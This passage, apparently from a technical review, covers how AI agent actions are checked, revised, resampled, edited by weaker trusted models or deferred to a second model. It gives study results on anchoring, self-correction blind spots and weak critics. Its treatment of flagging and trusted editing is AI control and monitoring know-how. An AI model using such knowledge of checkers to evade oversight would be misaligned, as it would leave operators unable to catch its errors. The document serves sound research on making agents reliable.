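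Many of the alarms on those mathematics problems came after the first step. That step may have been wrong, or the checker may have flagged it only because the problem was hard, in which case a redraw would not help.

### Early mistakes and late checks

Before training their verifier, Zou and colleagues compared checking different sets of steps. Another model labeled each step by phase of work, and MiniMax then chose among five candidate actions in the selected phase.

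| Steps checked | Share of steps | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| All | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |
| Every fifth | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| Exploring the code | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68 |
| Writing the fix | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| Testing the fix | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97 |
| Closing the task | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |

Checking the closing steps, where the agent declares the work done, gave the best result at the lowest cost. But each row with checking comes from a single run, and the best and worst rows differ by only eight tasks, about the same as the spread between unchecked runs. The table is good evidence that checking fewer steps saves money, and weak evidence about which phase matters most. (The costs also leave out the model that sorted the steps.)

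A closing step can ruin a good fix. In four runs on a bug in astropy, an astronomy library, MiniMax corrected how the software reads units and regenerated a table that the correction needed. All four versions passed the agent's own checks. In two runs, MiniMax submitted both files and solved the task. In the other two, it dropped the table while tidying up and submitted a version it had never tested. Requiring the agent to rerun the test before submitting if a file has changed since the last successful test could prevent this without a verifier.

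Other mistakes start much earlier. Shen and colleagues located the decisive step in each of 47 coding runs. The median decisive step came 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 runs it came at or before the agent's first edit. Most decisive steps were reads, as were most steps overall. Only 6% were edits, but language-model judges assigned 31% of the blame to edits, where the wrong idea became visible in the code. In 30 of the runs, the agent's chance of success fell over several steps rather than all at once, so correcting a single action might not have been enough.

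Late checks are still valuable because the step that causes a mistake may be hard to repair directly. For example, opening a file is usually sensible, and redrawing that step returns the same text. The mistake is in what the agent concludes from the text. Shen and colleagues found that the point of no return came a median of six steps after the decisive step, which leaves some time to notice a wrong conclusion when the agent acts on it. If the system notices after that point, it may have to restore an earlier state.

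Web agents also fail by finishing too soon. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) compared successful and failed runs of the same task from the last state they shared. Where the failed run ended early, the successful one typically went on to inspect the page or open another. A check before the final answer could therefore test whether the agent has looked at everything the task requires.

The phone company's agent is right to fetch the account record, even if it then misreads the record. The roaming call is the better place for a check, because the wrong code is visible by then and can be compared with the record.

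## Is it better to revise a failed attempt or to start afresh?

After an action fails a check, revising it lets the model use information about what went wrong and keep the parts that were right. But if the failed attempt used a bad approach, a model that reads it may stick to that approach. Starting afresh avoids this but discards the information about what went wrong.

### Early doubts about self-correction

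By 2023, several research groups had reported large gains from having models criticise and improve their own answers. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed that much of this gain came from how those groups had run their tests. Huang's team had GPT-4 solve 200 school mathematics problems, review each solution, and then answer again using the review. It got 191 right at first, 183 after one review and 178 after two.

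When the researchers instead used the known answers to stop the process as soon as GPT-4 was right, it finished with 195 correct answers. Some earlier studies had also worked this way, so revision could never turn a right answer into a wrong one. Operators can't do this in practice, because they use the model to get answers they don't already have.

Review did more harm on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, where one round cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 76% to 38%. The wrong options in that test often look plausible, and asking the model to find problems with an answer makes it more likely to choose another.

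On a writing task with fixed requirements, the score rose from 53% to 61% after self-correction, but the feedback prompt described the task more fully than the original instructions had. When Huang and colleagues put the full description in the first prompt, the score was 82% without revision, and revision lowered it to 75%.

They also compared revision with independent draws. Copies of GPT-3.5 that read and criticised each other's solutions to mathematics problems reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses, while a simple vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

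In these experiments, nothing outside the model showed whether an answer was wrong, but when the answer is a program, the system can run it to check. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) gave models the error message from a failed test and had them explain the fault and write a repaired program. They compared this with generating the same total number of programs from scratch. On APPS, a set of competition and interview problems, GPT-4 solved 5% more problems with ten first drafts and one repair of each than with 20 fresh drafts. With two first drafts and ten repairs of each, it solved 3% fewer than with 22 fresh drafts.

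Repair worked best when the system spread its repair attempts over many drafts. The researchers suggest this is because a larger set of drafts is more likely to include one close to a correct program.

The main weakness in GPT-4's self-repair was its diagnosis of the faults. Sixteen people wrote feedback on 40 of its failed programs, and the share of repairs that passed rose from 33% with GPT-4's own feedback to 53% with theirs. On the hardest problems, the share rose from 4% to 15%. GPT-4's explanation of the fault was obviously wrong in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the people.

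### Testing feedback against a placebo

A revision prompt gives the model another try, shows it the failed attempt, and usually adds some information about the failure. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) tested these parts separately.

Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model for programming, wrote short Python functions for 378 tasks. Each model made one attempt at temperature zero. Every failed task then got up to eight retries at temperature 0.8, stopping at the first success. There were four kinds of retry:

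- **Fresh draw:** the model sees only the original task.
- **Failure notice:** the model also sees its failed program and a statement that the program is incorrect, with no details.
- **Test output:** the model sees its failed program, an input on which it failed, the expected result and the actual result.
- **Reflection:** the model sees the same test output and has to explain the failure before rewriting the program.

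The failure notice serves as a control, like a placebo in a drug trial. If the test output contains useful information, agents that receive it should solve more tasks than agents that receive the notice. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Kind of retry | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| Fresh draw | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
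| Failure notice | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| Reflection | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

Fresh draws did better than every form of revision at the two smaller model sizes, although the lead over reflection at 3 billion parameters was not statistically significant. At 7 billion, fresh draws tied with the best form of revision. Revision with test output raised the smallest model's score by 12 points compared with no retry, but asking the same model again without any feedback raised it by 18.

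The test output was not measurably better than the placebo, with a difference of 0 to 2.6 points that was not significant at any size. This is surprising because the output let the model see inputs from the same tests that Verma used for scoring, which should have made the tasks easier.

Fresh draws also used the fewest output tokens. For the smallest model, they used half as many as revision with test output and less than a fifth as many as reflection. For the two larger models, they used about 10% fewer than revision with test output. About half of all gains came from the first two retries, and the seventh and eighth added almost nothing.

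### Anchoring on the failed attempt

Verma's explanation is anchoring, meaning that a model that sees its failed program tends to make small edits to it instead of looking for a different solution. To test this, Verma compared the text of each new program with the one before it. The two were nearly identical in 33% to 68% of revisions, but in only 2% to 14% of fresh draws. *Feedback That Backfires* found the same tendency in small models' tool calls.

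Reflection weakened anchoring, reducing the number of near-identical programs by about a third, and it was the best form of revision for the two larger models. But it never did significantly better than fresh draws, and it needed at least 2.5 times as many tokens.

The harm seems to come from the small model's own failed program rather than from confusion caused by a longer prompt. When Verma lengthened the prompt with two solved examples from other tasks, it made no significant difference. That test used first attempts rather than retries, however, so the comparison isn't exact.

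If anchoring is the cause, it should do less harm when the first attempt is better, because the program the model anchors on has less wrong with it. Verma repeated the experiment with two DeepSeek-Coder models and an uncompressed version of the smallest Qwen model. Across all six setups, the penalty for seeing the failed program shrank as the success rate of first attempts rose, with a correlation of 0.96 in magnitude. The weakest model got 20% of tasks right at first and lost 13.8 points, while the strongest got 71% right and lost 1.9.

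Part of that correlation arises because weaker models fail more tasks, which gives them more retries in which anchoring can do harm. Dividing the penalty by the share of failed tasks gives 17% for both the weakest model and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, even though the Qwen model's first attempts were right three times as often. The penalty per failed task is clearly lower only for the two largest models, at 11% and 7%, and the correlation after this adjustment drops to about 0.6. Anchoring may well do less harm in better models, but this experiment is only weak evidence for that.

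### When revision matched fresh draws

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026), published three months before Verma's study, seems to contradict it. Arimbur gave seven models up to four rounds of revision with the error message from the failed test. For four of the models, Arimbur also sampled five independent programs for each of the 164 problems in HumanEval.

| Model | Solved with revision | Solved with five fresh draws | Tokens, revision | Tokens, fresh draws |
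|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195,000 | 219,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 | 255,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 | 231,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 | 223,000 |

Revision won with two models, tied with one and lost with the smallest. It also used 11% to 54% fewer tokens.

Revision probably saved tokens mainly because it stopped at the first success, whereas the figures for fresh draws appear to cover all five programs for every problem. Qwen3 solved 88% of the problems on its first attempt, so most of its other draws were unnecessary. By a rough calculation, fresh draws that also stopped at the first success would have needed about 100,000 tokens or fewer for each model, and fewer than revision in all four cases. A revision uses more tokens per attempt because its prompt also contains the failed program and the error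 message.

The differences in accuracy are also small. Revision leads by four problems for Llama 3.3 70B and by six for Scout. The lead of four could easily be chance, because in another of Arimbur's experiments the number of problems that Llama 3.3 70B solved on its first attempt varied from 133 to 138 between sessions, with the same prompt and at temperature zero.

Arimbur also points out that the two methods ran at different temperatures. Revision started from the model's most likely program and used temperature zero throughout, while the fresh draws all used temperature 0.8. Verma's comparison is cleaner because every kind of retry followed the same first attempt and used the same temperature.

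### Does model strength explain the difference?

The next table combines the two studies. The last column is the percentage of tasks each model solved with revision minus the percentage it solved with fresh draws. The Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder results come from Verma and are for revision with test output. The other results come from Arimbur.

| Model | Right on first attempt | Revision minus fresh draws |
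|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 20% | −11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 57% | −6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 60% | −4.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 61% | −2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 71% | −1.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76% | +3.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% | +2.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 88% | 0.0 |

The studies mostly agree once model strength is taken into account. Starting afresh is clearly better than revising for weak models and about equal for models of medium strength, while revision may have a small advantage for stronger ones. Model strength is therefore the most likely reason their conclusions differ. However, when a model fails only 12% of tasks, neither method can gain much over the other, so the small differences at the bottom of the table don't prove that the methods are equally good at repairing a given failure.

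The number of attempts is less likely to explain the difference. Arimbur allowed five and Verma nine, but for Verma's two smaller models, fresh attempts were already doing better than revisions well before the last retry.

The effect of the benchmark is harder to judge because both studies used short, self-contained functions. On APPS, Olausson and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 gained most from repair on the hardest problems. They also found that as tasks get easier, a model becomes more likely both to repair a program and to write a correct new one. This makes it hard to predict which method will work better on a new set of tasks.

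None of these experiments covers an agent that has spent fifty steps changing a large project. A ten-line function is quick to rewrite, but starting a long piece of work again discards everything the agent got right and gives it many new chances to go wrong. The results apply more directly to single actions, such as a command or a tool call. In the roaming example, the whole action is one line, so resampling it discards almost nothing.

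### A blind spot for one's own errors

A failed test shows the model that its attempt was wrong. Without tests, the model has to notice the mistake itself, and there is some evidence that models are worse at this when the mistake is their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. For instance, a model will usually object to "1 + 1 is 3" in a user's message, but if the same sentence is in its own reply, it may end the reply there without correcting it.

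Tsui defines the blind spot as the share of corrections a model stops making when the same errors appear in its own reply instead of the user's message. If a model corrects 80% of errors in users' messages but only 20% of the same errors in its own replies, its blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without special training in reasoning. For reasoning models, it was small and sometimes negative.

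The blind spot seems to come from training data. The examples used to train ordinary chat models rarely show a writer making a mistake and then correcting it. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples that did, which reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89% without any training.

These results concern errors that Tsui planted. The models caught only 4% to 11% of their own uncorrected errors when these were shown as part of a user's message. In the other cases, the model may not have known the right answer. A system could still use this trick, but it would also have to measure how often the model objects to right answers.

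The blind spot doesn't explain anchoring. Both Verma and Arimbur put the failed program into a new request, so the models were not continuing their own replies.

### Do stronger models make deeper errors?

According to *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, the mistakes of stronger models are harder to correct.

Arimbur's results give this claim mixed support. Weak and strong models made much the same kinds of error, and the most common failure in every model was a program that ran but gave the wrong result. Revision fixed about 45% of these failures, compared with 66% of syntax errors and 77% of errors caused by an undefined name. An undefined name appears in the error message, but it is hard to work out the cause of a wrong result from the result alone.

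The weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, repaired 30% of its failures, and Gemini 2.5 Flash repaired 73%, the opposite of what the claim predicts. But Qwen3 32B, which had the highest success rate on first attempts, repaired only 8 of its 20 failures (40%). With so few failures per model, neither comparison is strong evidence.

### Self-review in recent models

Whether a review helps depends heavily on whether the model can check its answer. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models revise their answers without outside information. On one benchmark, SAT, the models had to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 74% of its wrong answers on SAT and made none of its right answers wrong.

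The same model did much worse on multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. It corrected 20% of its wrong answers but changed 38% of its right ones to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%. In a word game where players give one-word clues, it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. Clues have no clear standard of correctness, so the model mostly changed them just because it was asked to revise.

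*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* shows a similar contrast across 29 open models. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no questions about a passage, but for only 10 of 28 on school mathematics. A model can redo a calculation, but it can only revise a yes-or-no answer by flipping it. On the yes-or-no questions, wording that pushed models harder to switch answers added more errors than corrections.

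The most recent evidence comes from a harder task. Engineers who run language models on large computer clusters use simulators to compare designs, such as those for distributing requests among machines. In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) planted a flaw in such a simulator and asked thirteen models to choose the best of four designs. The flawed simulator still recommended the right design in half of the problems and a wrong one in the other half.

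Each model made a choice and was then asked to review it and name any flaw that mattered, without being told whether the choice was right. Every model faced 58 problems three times each, making 174 choices. The table shows seven of the thirteen models.

| Model | Right at first | Corrected | Spoiled | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 153 | 14 | 1 | 166 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 137 | 14 | 1 | 150 |
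| Grok 4.7 | 102 | 23 | 9 | 116 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 95 | 21 | 2 | 114 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94 | 20 | 4 | 110 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89 | 31 | 10 | 110 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89 | 17 | 15 | 91 |

Reviewing their own work helped twelve of the thirteen models, a far better result than Huang and colleagues got in 2023. GPT-6 Astra corrected two-thirds of its wrong choices and made fewer than 1% of its right ones wrong. Because it was already right 88% of the time, review at the same correction rate would have stopped helping if it had made about 9% of the right choices wrong. A strong model can therefore benefit from reviewing its own work if it rarely changes a right answer.

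GPT-5.6 Sol's 31 corrections are less impressive than they seem. All of them were on problems where the simulator recommended the wrong design, and all 10 new errors were on problems where it recommended the right one. The review made the model less likely to follow the simulator in general, which happened to help more often than it hurt. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the same shift produced 17 corrections and 15 new errors.

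Some of the corrections also came from the models doing work during review that they had skipped earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol read the flawed part of the simulator's code before its first choice in only 4% of conversations, but had read it by the end of the review in 80%. When Hwang and colleagues told it to read the code and check it against the system's description before choosing, it ended with 119 right choices after review instead of 110. This resembles the 2023 writing task, where a better first prompt helped more than revision did.

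Neither Hwang and colleagues nor Stav and colleagues ran an independent second attempt, so starting afresh might have done just as well in both studies.

### Choosing by type of failure

No experiment described here compares revising with starting afresh separately for each type of failure, so any rule for choosing between them is tentative. Still, the evidence suggests a few sensible defaults.

If an error message identifies the fault, such as an undefined variable or a missing argument, the system should try one revision using that message. Models usually fix such errors, and the rest of the attempt may be fine.

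If a test shows only that the result is wrong, a weak model should start afresh. For a stronger model, the choice matters less, and generating several fresh attempts and revising each one once may be a good compromise. If a revision comes back almost unchanged, the model is probably anchored to the failed attempt, and the system should discard it. The harness can detect an almost unchanged revision by comparing the two texts, without calling another model.

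When the checker has information that the model missed, the system can add it to the original instructions and leave out the failed attempt, which might otherwise anchor the model. For the roaming call, the system could add "Use the code of the line whose number the customer gave." Verma's experiment always included the failed program with the test output, so it didn't test this approach, but it seems the most promising one to try next.

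If the checker flags an action without identifying a specific error, asking the model to review the action makes sense when the model can compare it with something definite, such as an account record or a list of requirements. Otherwise, sampling a new action is safer, provided that the checker flags wrong actions more often than right ones in the same situation.

Long tasks are the main exception to starting afresh. If most of a large change to a program is right, revising the faulty part will usually be better than repeating the whole task, because starting afresh would throw away the correct work. This is a judgement, since the experiments on short functions can't settle the question.

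## Can a weaker model edit a stronger model's work without breaking it?

If an agent keeps making the same mistake, the operator can bring in a second model. In trusted editing, that model is often less skilled than the agent.

A weaker model can help in three ways. It can rewrite the agent's action, and the system then executes the new version. It can criticise the action and leave the agent to correct it. Or it can give the agent something to read before acting, such as its own attempt at the task. For the roaming call, an editor would replace the line code, a critic would point out that the code doesn't match the customer's number, and a helper would show the agent its own version of the call.

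An editor's mistakes go straight into the action. A mistaken critique or a bad attempt does harm only if the agent follows it.

### Finding a fault is easier than fixing it

Checking an answer can take much less skill than producing it. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) gives the example of factoring a number into primes. It takes many attempts to find that 8,633 is 97 × 89, but a single multiplication confirms it. Similarly, a critic only has to notice one wrong detail in a long program, while the agent writing it has to get hundreds of details right.

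Fixing a mistake takes more than finding it. Multiplying 97 by 87 shows that these are not the factors of 8,633, but it doesn't show what the factors are. An editor also has to avoid breaking the parts that were right.

Even finding the fault isn't always easy. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) notes that some false claims are easy to detect because they contradict arithmetic, cited evidence or a formal specification, while detecting others takes about as much expertise as producing the right answer. A model with the account record can easily detect the wrong line code, but a flawed plan for restructuring a database may be harder to detect.

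Judges, like test suites, miss a larger share of errors when a stronger model makes them. Zhou and colleagues found this when they had 15 models judge each other's answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning problems. The strongest model in the study was about as good as GPT-4o, but an editor weaker than its agent faces the same difficulty.

### When the weaker model rewrites the work

Few studies have directly tested weaker editors. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest test, in which Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 reviewed each other's programs for 116 medium and hard competition problems. The reviewer read the problem and the program but could not run any code, then returned either the original or a corrected version. Claude was the stronger programmer on these problems, solving 106 alone to GPT-5.5's 83.

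| Writer | Reviewer | Right before | Wrong programs corrected | Right programs spoiled | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 106 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 104 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 98 |

GPT-5.5, the weaker model, made Claude's work worse, while Claude greatly improved GPT-5.5's. Part of the difference is the base-rate effect, since Claude left only ten wrong programs to fix. If GPT-5.5 had fixed and broken Claude's programs at the same rates as its own, it would have fixed about 6 and broken about 8, which alone would have wiped out the benefit of reviewing. It did even worse because it fixed a smaller share of Claude's wrong programs than of its own, and broke a larger share of the correct ones.

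The loss of ten programs is barely statistically significant (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple comparisons), and the study covers only one pair of models. One of Claude's corrections only removed formatting marks that had stopped the scoring software from reading the program. If several of GPT-5.5's 33 failures were like this, the gap in programming skill was smaller than it looks.

Xiang and colleagues read some of the programs and concluded that helpful reviews repair one small fault, while harmful ones discard a working design. For instance, Claude had used a sorted list to solve a problem about the median of a moving window. GPT-5.5 replaced the list with a heap, and the new program failed.

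The researchers did not count how often this happened, and not all of their examples fit the pattern. They credit Claude with a careful local repair, but their table lists it as a repair GPT-5.5 made to its own program. One of GPT-5.5's three successful corrections of Claude's work replaced the whole method.

Other evidence makes their explanation more plausible. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) used a measure based on edit distance to assess how much models change beyond what a fix requires. GPT-5.5 scored 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.07. A more explicit prompt reduced unnecessary changes for all 14 models compared, and cut GPT-5.5's score to 0.16. It also raised the share of successful fixes for 12 of the models and lowered it by at most half a percentage point for the other two. Asking for small edits therefore seems worth doing by default.

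*CROCODIL* (2026) found that models also make more unnecessary changes to other models' code than to their own. This is a particular problem for trusted editing, where the editor always works on another model's output. In the same paper, training a small model, Olmo3 7B, to make smaller edits to such code did not lower its success rate.

### When the weaker model only criticises

Criticism has produced much better results than direct editing. In *3DCodeEdit* (2026), models had to edit programs that draw 3D objects, for example by making a chair's backrest taller without changing anything else. A separate reviewer, GPT-6-luna, looked at pictures of the result and described how they differed from the request. The model then revised its program, for up to eight rounds. GPT-6-luna completed only 36.9% of the 312 tasks when it wrote the edits itself.

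| Model writing the edits | One attempt | With its own reviews | With GPT-6-luna's reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 64.7% | 83.0% | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.6% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.6% | 69.9% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.0% | 37.2% | 50.3% |

GPT-6-luna was much worse at the task than the first three models, yet its reviews helped them about as much as their own reviews did. Some of the gain came from having more rounds. When GPT-6.1-sol reread its own code without new information, its score rose to 71.5%. The score rose to 75.6% when a reviewer reported only which requirements had failed, and to 85.6% when the model received a description of what was wrong.

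This task suits a weaker critic unusually well. A floating chair leg is hard to notice in the code but obvious in a picture, so the critic needed visual skill more than programming skill. The stronger model could also see the effect of bad advice and get new advice in the next round. An agent's tool call often has no picture to inspect, and the system may have to judge the call before it runs.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested criticism given without seeing the result. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, criticised answers by the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, which then revised them. Phi-4's score rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following instructions, and from 50.5% to 52.0% on graduate-level science questions. In a similar test with 60 competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-1.7B solved only 40% on its own, but its criticism raised Qwen3-8B's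 score from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems.

These comparisons don't show how much the criticism contributed, because the baseline was a first answer rather than a revision without criticism. Another of their experiments suggests that general advice sometimes helped almost as much as comments on the particular answer. Phi-4 made four attempts at each task, and the researchers counted the task as solved if any attempt was right. On the instruction-following test, it solved 72% without criticism, 85% when each attempt received its own criticism, and 83% when all four received the same randomly chosen criticism. On the science questions, however, using the same criticism for all four attempts lowered the score from 77% to 72%, below the 75% that Phi-4 reached without criticism.

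### Can training make a small critic useful?

Researchers were training models to criticise programs by 2024. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded a critic according to whether its feedback led to a correct program. The feedback also helped code-writing models stronger than the one the critic had trained with. These critics commented on finished programs, whereas an agent may need advice halfway through a long task.

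In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter critic to advise larger coding agents every five or ten steps. The critic looked for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a failed command, and gave general advice about what to do next. Near the end of a run, it also reminded the agent to submit its work. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified problems solved.

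| Agent | No critic | Untrained critic | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8 | 10.2 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0 | 20.2 | 26.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.8 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6 | 29.8 | 35.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4 | 16.8 | 34.8 |
| o3-mini | 19.0 | 20.4 | 28.2 |

The trained critic helped every agent, whereas Vasudev and colleagues found that a critic did harm when it only warned the agent that it might fail. Part of GLM-4.7-Flash's gain came from finishing more often, as it submitted its work in 79% of runs, up from 36%. GPT-OSS-120B already submitted its work in 95% of runs. Its gain seems to have come from better direction, as it edited a relevant file in 76% of runs, up from 57%.

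The untrained critic had the opposite effect on GPT-OSS-120B, lowering that share to 47%. A larger untrained critic, with 8 billion parameters, invented commands in 19% of its comments. In 330 of its 354 warnings, it made nearly the same complaint, that the agent had not verified its work.

The critics' scores are slightly inflated because the researchers tried advice every five and every ten steps and reported the better result. More importantly, the trained critic was a small model that had learned from comments by Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger programmer than any of these agents, so it was passing on some of the stronger model's judgement. The "untrained critic" column is closer to the situation of an operator who asks an older trusted model for criticism.

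Gandhi and colleagues recommend that small critics give general advice rather than exact commands. Training on general advice led to only three to six more solved problems out of 500 than training on detailed advice, too few to be convincing. But when Claude Opus 4.6 was the critic, Qwen3-32B solved 26.8% of the problems with general advice and 40.6% with exact commands and code. The agent often copied the detailed advice. In 23 of 50 runs, more than 30% of the lines in its final fix came directly from the critic. A critic that writes the code is in effect an editor, so the quality of its advice depends on how well it can program.

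*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) proposes rewarding criticism only if it identifies a real weakness, the model being criticized follows it, and the targeted part of the answer improves. An operator can use the same conditions to test a critic, since even a correct comment doesn't repair anything if the agent can't act on it.

### When the stronger model reads the weaker one's attempt

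Reitich tested how supplied material affects two small models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral. Each model first attempted 500 arithmetic problems alone, then attempted each one again with the other model's worked solution in its prompt. Working alone, Llama got 83.8% right and Mistral got 34.6%.

Given Mistral's solutions, Llama corrected 32 of its wrong answers but changed 114 right ones to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell to 67.4%. Given Llama's solutions, Mistral corrected 263 wrong answers and changed only 10 right ones to wrong ones, which raised its accuracy to 85.2%. Mistral then had only seven more right answers than Llama had alone, so an operator would gain little from involving Mistral.

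The loss occurred at more than one level of difficulty. Reitich sorted the problems into five levels by how deeply the calculations were nested, estimated the correction and corruption rates on two sets of problems, and used them to predict the result on a third. The rates predicted that Mistral's solutions would lower Llama's accuracy at every level. Averaged over the three choices of the third set, using the solutions lowered Llama's accuracy from 85% to 65%.

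Reitich's programming experiment started with 357 short programs that Llama had written and that passed their tests. Llama broke 28 of them when it revised them without help, and 100 when its prompt also included material that Mistral had written for the same task. Of those 100, 83 had survived the revision without Mistral's material. Because the experiment included no wrong programs, it couldn't measure whether the material might also have helped Llama fix them. Reitich also doesn't report how well Mistral writes programs alone, so the experiment doesn't establish that the harm came from a weaker programmer.

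Neither experiment tests direct editing, because in both, the model that received the material wrote the final answer. An editor might change more or less than that model did. Current agents may also be better at ignoring bad material than these small models were.

Discussions between models show a similar risk. In *SLMJury* (2026), a small model judged answers with 87.8% accuracy alone but only 84.5% in a discussion with two weaker models. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) examined 487 cases in which a model adopted another model's answer only after reading its reasoning. The model corrected a wrong answer in 146 cases, replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 166, and swapped one wrong answer for another in 175. The other models were not necessarily weaker, so persuasive reasoning can mislead a model even when it comes from an equally strong one.

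### Conditions for a safe edit

No study described here tests a weaker model that edits only flagged tool calls, which is how trusted editing would usually work. Xiang and colleagues had the reviewer check every program, so most of the programs it reviewed were already correct. A good checker would send the reviewer a larger share of incorrect work. The conditions below are therefore reasonable inferences from related experiments.

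Editing is safest when the fault is small and confined to one place. In the roaming call, only the line code is wrong, so the harness can let the editor change that value and reject any other change. Such a restriction protects a program less, because changing one line can affect many others.

A written rule also helps a weaker model, because it can compare the action with the rule instead of working out what a good action would be. Even a small model can check whether the line code matches the customer's number, but if told to "make sure this is the right setting", it has to solve the whole task again. The successful reviewer in *3DCodeEdit* worked from a checklist it had written from the request, though the study didn't test the same reviewer without one.

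The system should also test the edit before accepting it. If it had run a perfect test on each of Claude's programs and on GPT-5.5's version, and kept whichever passed, it would have kept the 3 corrections and rejected the 13 corruptions. The number of correct programs would have risen from 106 to 109 instead of falling to 96. With real tests, the benefit would be smaller.

The choice of tests matters. *TDAD* (2026) gave a coding agent a map of which existing tests its changes could affect, and the rate at which the agent broke working features fell from 6.1% to 1.8%. Telling the agent to follow a test-first procedure without giving it the map raised the rate to 9.9%. The agent made the edits itself, but a second model editing its work would need the same information.

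The editor must be free to leave a correct action unchanged, but permission alone may not be enough. GPT-5.5 was allowed to return Claude's programs unchanged, and it still broke 13 correct ones. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking the editor to decide whether any change is needed before it writes one, but they did not test this. The system could also require the editor to name the rule that the action breaks, and keep the original action if the editor can't name one.

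Missing context makes editing riskier. Without the account record, the editor could only guess the line code. Real code review also gives some reason for caution. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI agents, compared with 56.5% of those made by people. Adopted AI suggestions were also followed by larger increases in code size and complexity than adopted human ones. The comparison doesn't show why, but a reviewer that knows less about a project may well suggest additions it doesn't need.

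An editor can have all the relevant files and still not understand the design. It may then remove a check that looks redundant or replace a data structure whose purpose it has missed, as GPT-5.5 did with the sorted list. The weaker model should probably describe the suspected fault instead and let the agent write the correction. This only works if the agent will try to fix its mistake. If the operator doubts that it will, they have to choose between a risky edit and giving the whole decision to another model.

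## When should a flagged action be handed to another model?

A model that takes over a flagged decision works only from the situation, without the flagged action that an editor would start from, so the outcome of deferral depends on how often that model would be right by itself.

Handing flagged actions to a second model reduces errors if that model errs less often than the agent on those actions. In the 1,000-action example, the checker flags 135 actions, of which 40 (30%) are wrong, and misses 10 other errors. A second model that errs on 40% of the flagged actions gets 54 of them wrong, which raises the total from 50 errors to 64. A model that errs on 20% gets 27 wrong, which lowers the total to 37.

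Deferral reduces errors only if the second model makes fewer mistakes than the agent on the flagged actions, and its average accuracy over all actions may not show whether it does. Suppose the agent gets 50 of 1,000 actions wrong, 40 of them flagged, and the second model would get 100 wrong. If 27 of the second model's errors fall on flagged actions, deferral lowers the total from 50 to 37, but if 54 do, deferral raises it to 64. The average is enough to justify deferral only if the second model would make fewer than 40 errors in the 1,000 actions, because it would then help even if all of them fell on flagged actions. A model with 45 errors is slightly better than the agent overall but could still raise the total if more than 40 of its errors fell on flagged actions.

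An operator can measure the second model's error rate on flagged actions by testing it on a sample with known answers. With 135 such actions, a measured rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, which is barely small enough to distinguish it from 30%.

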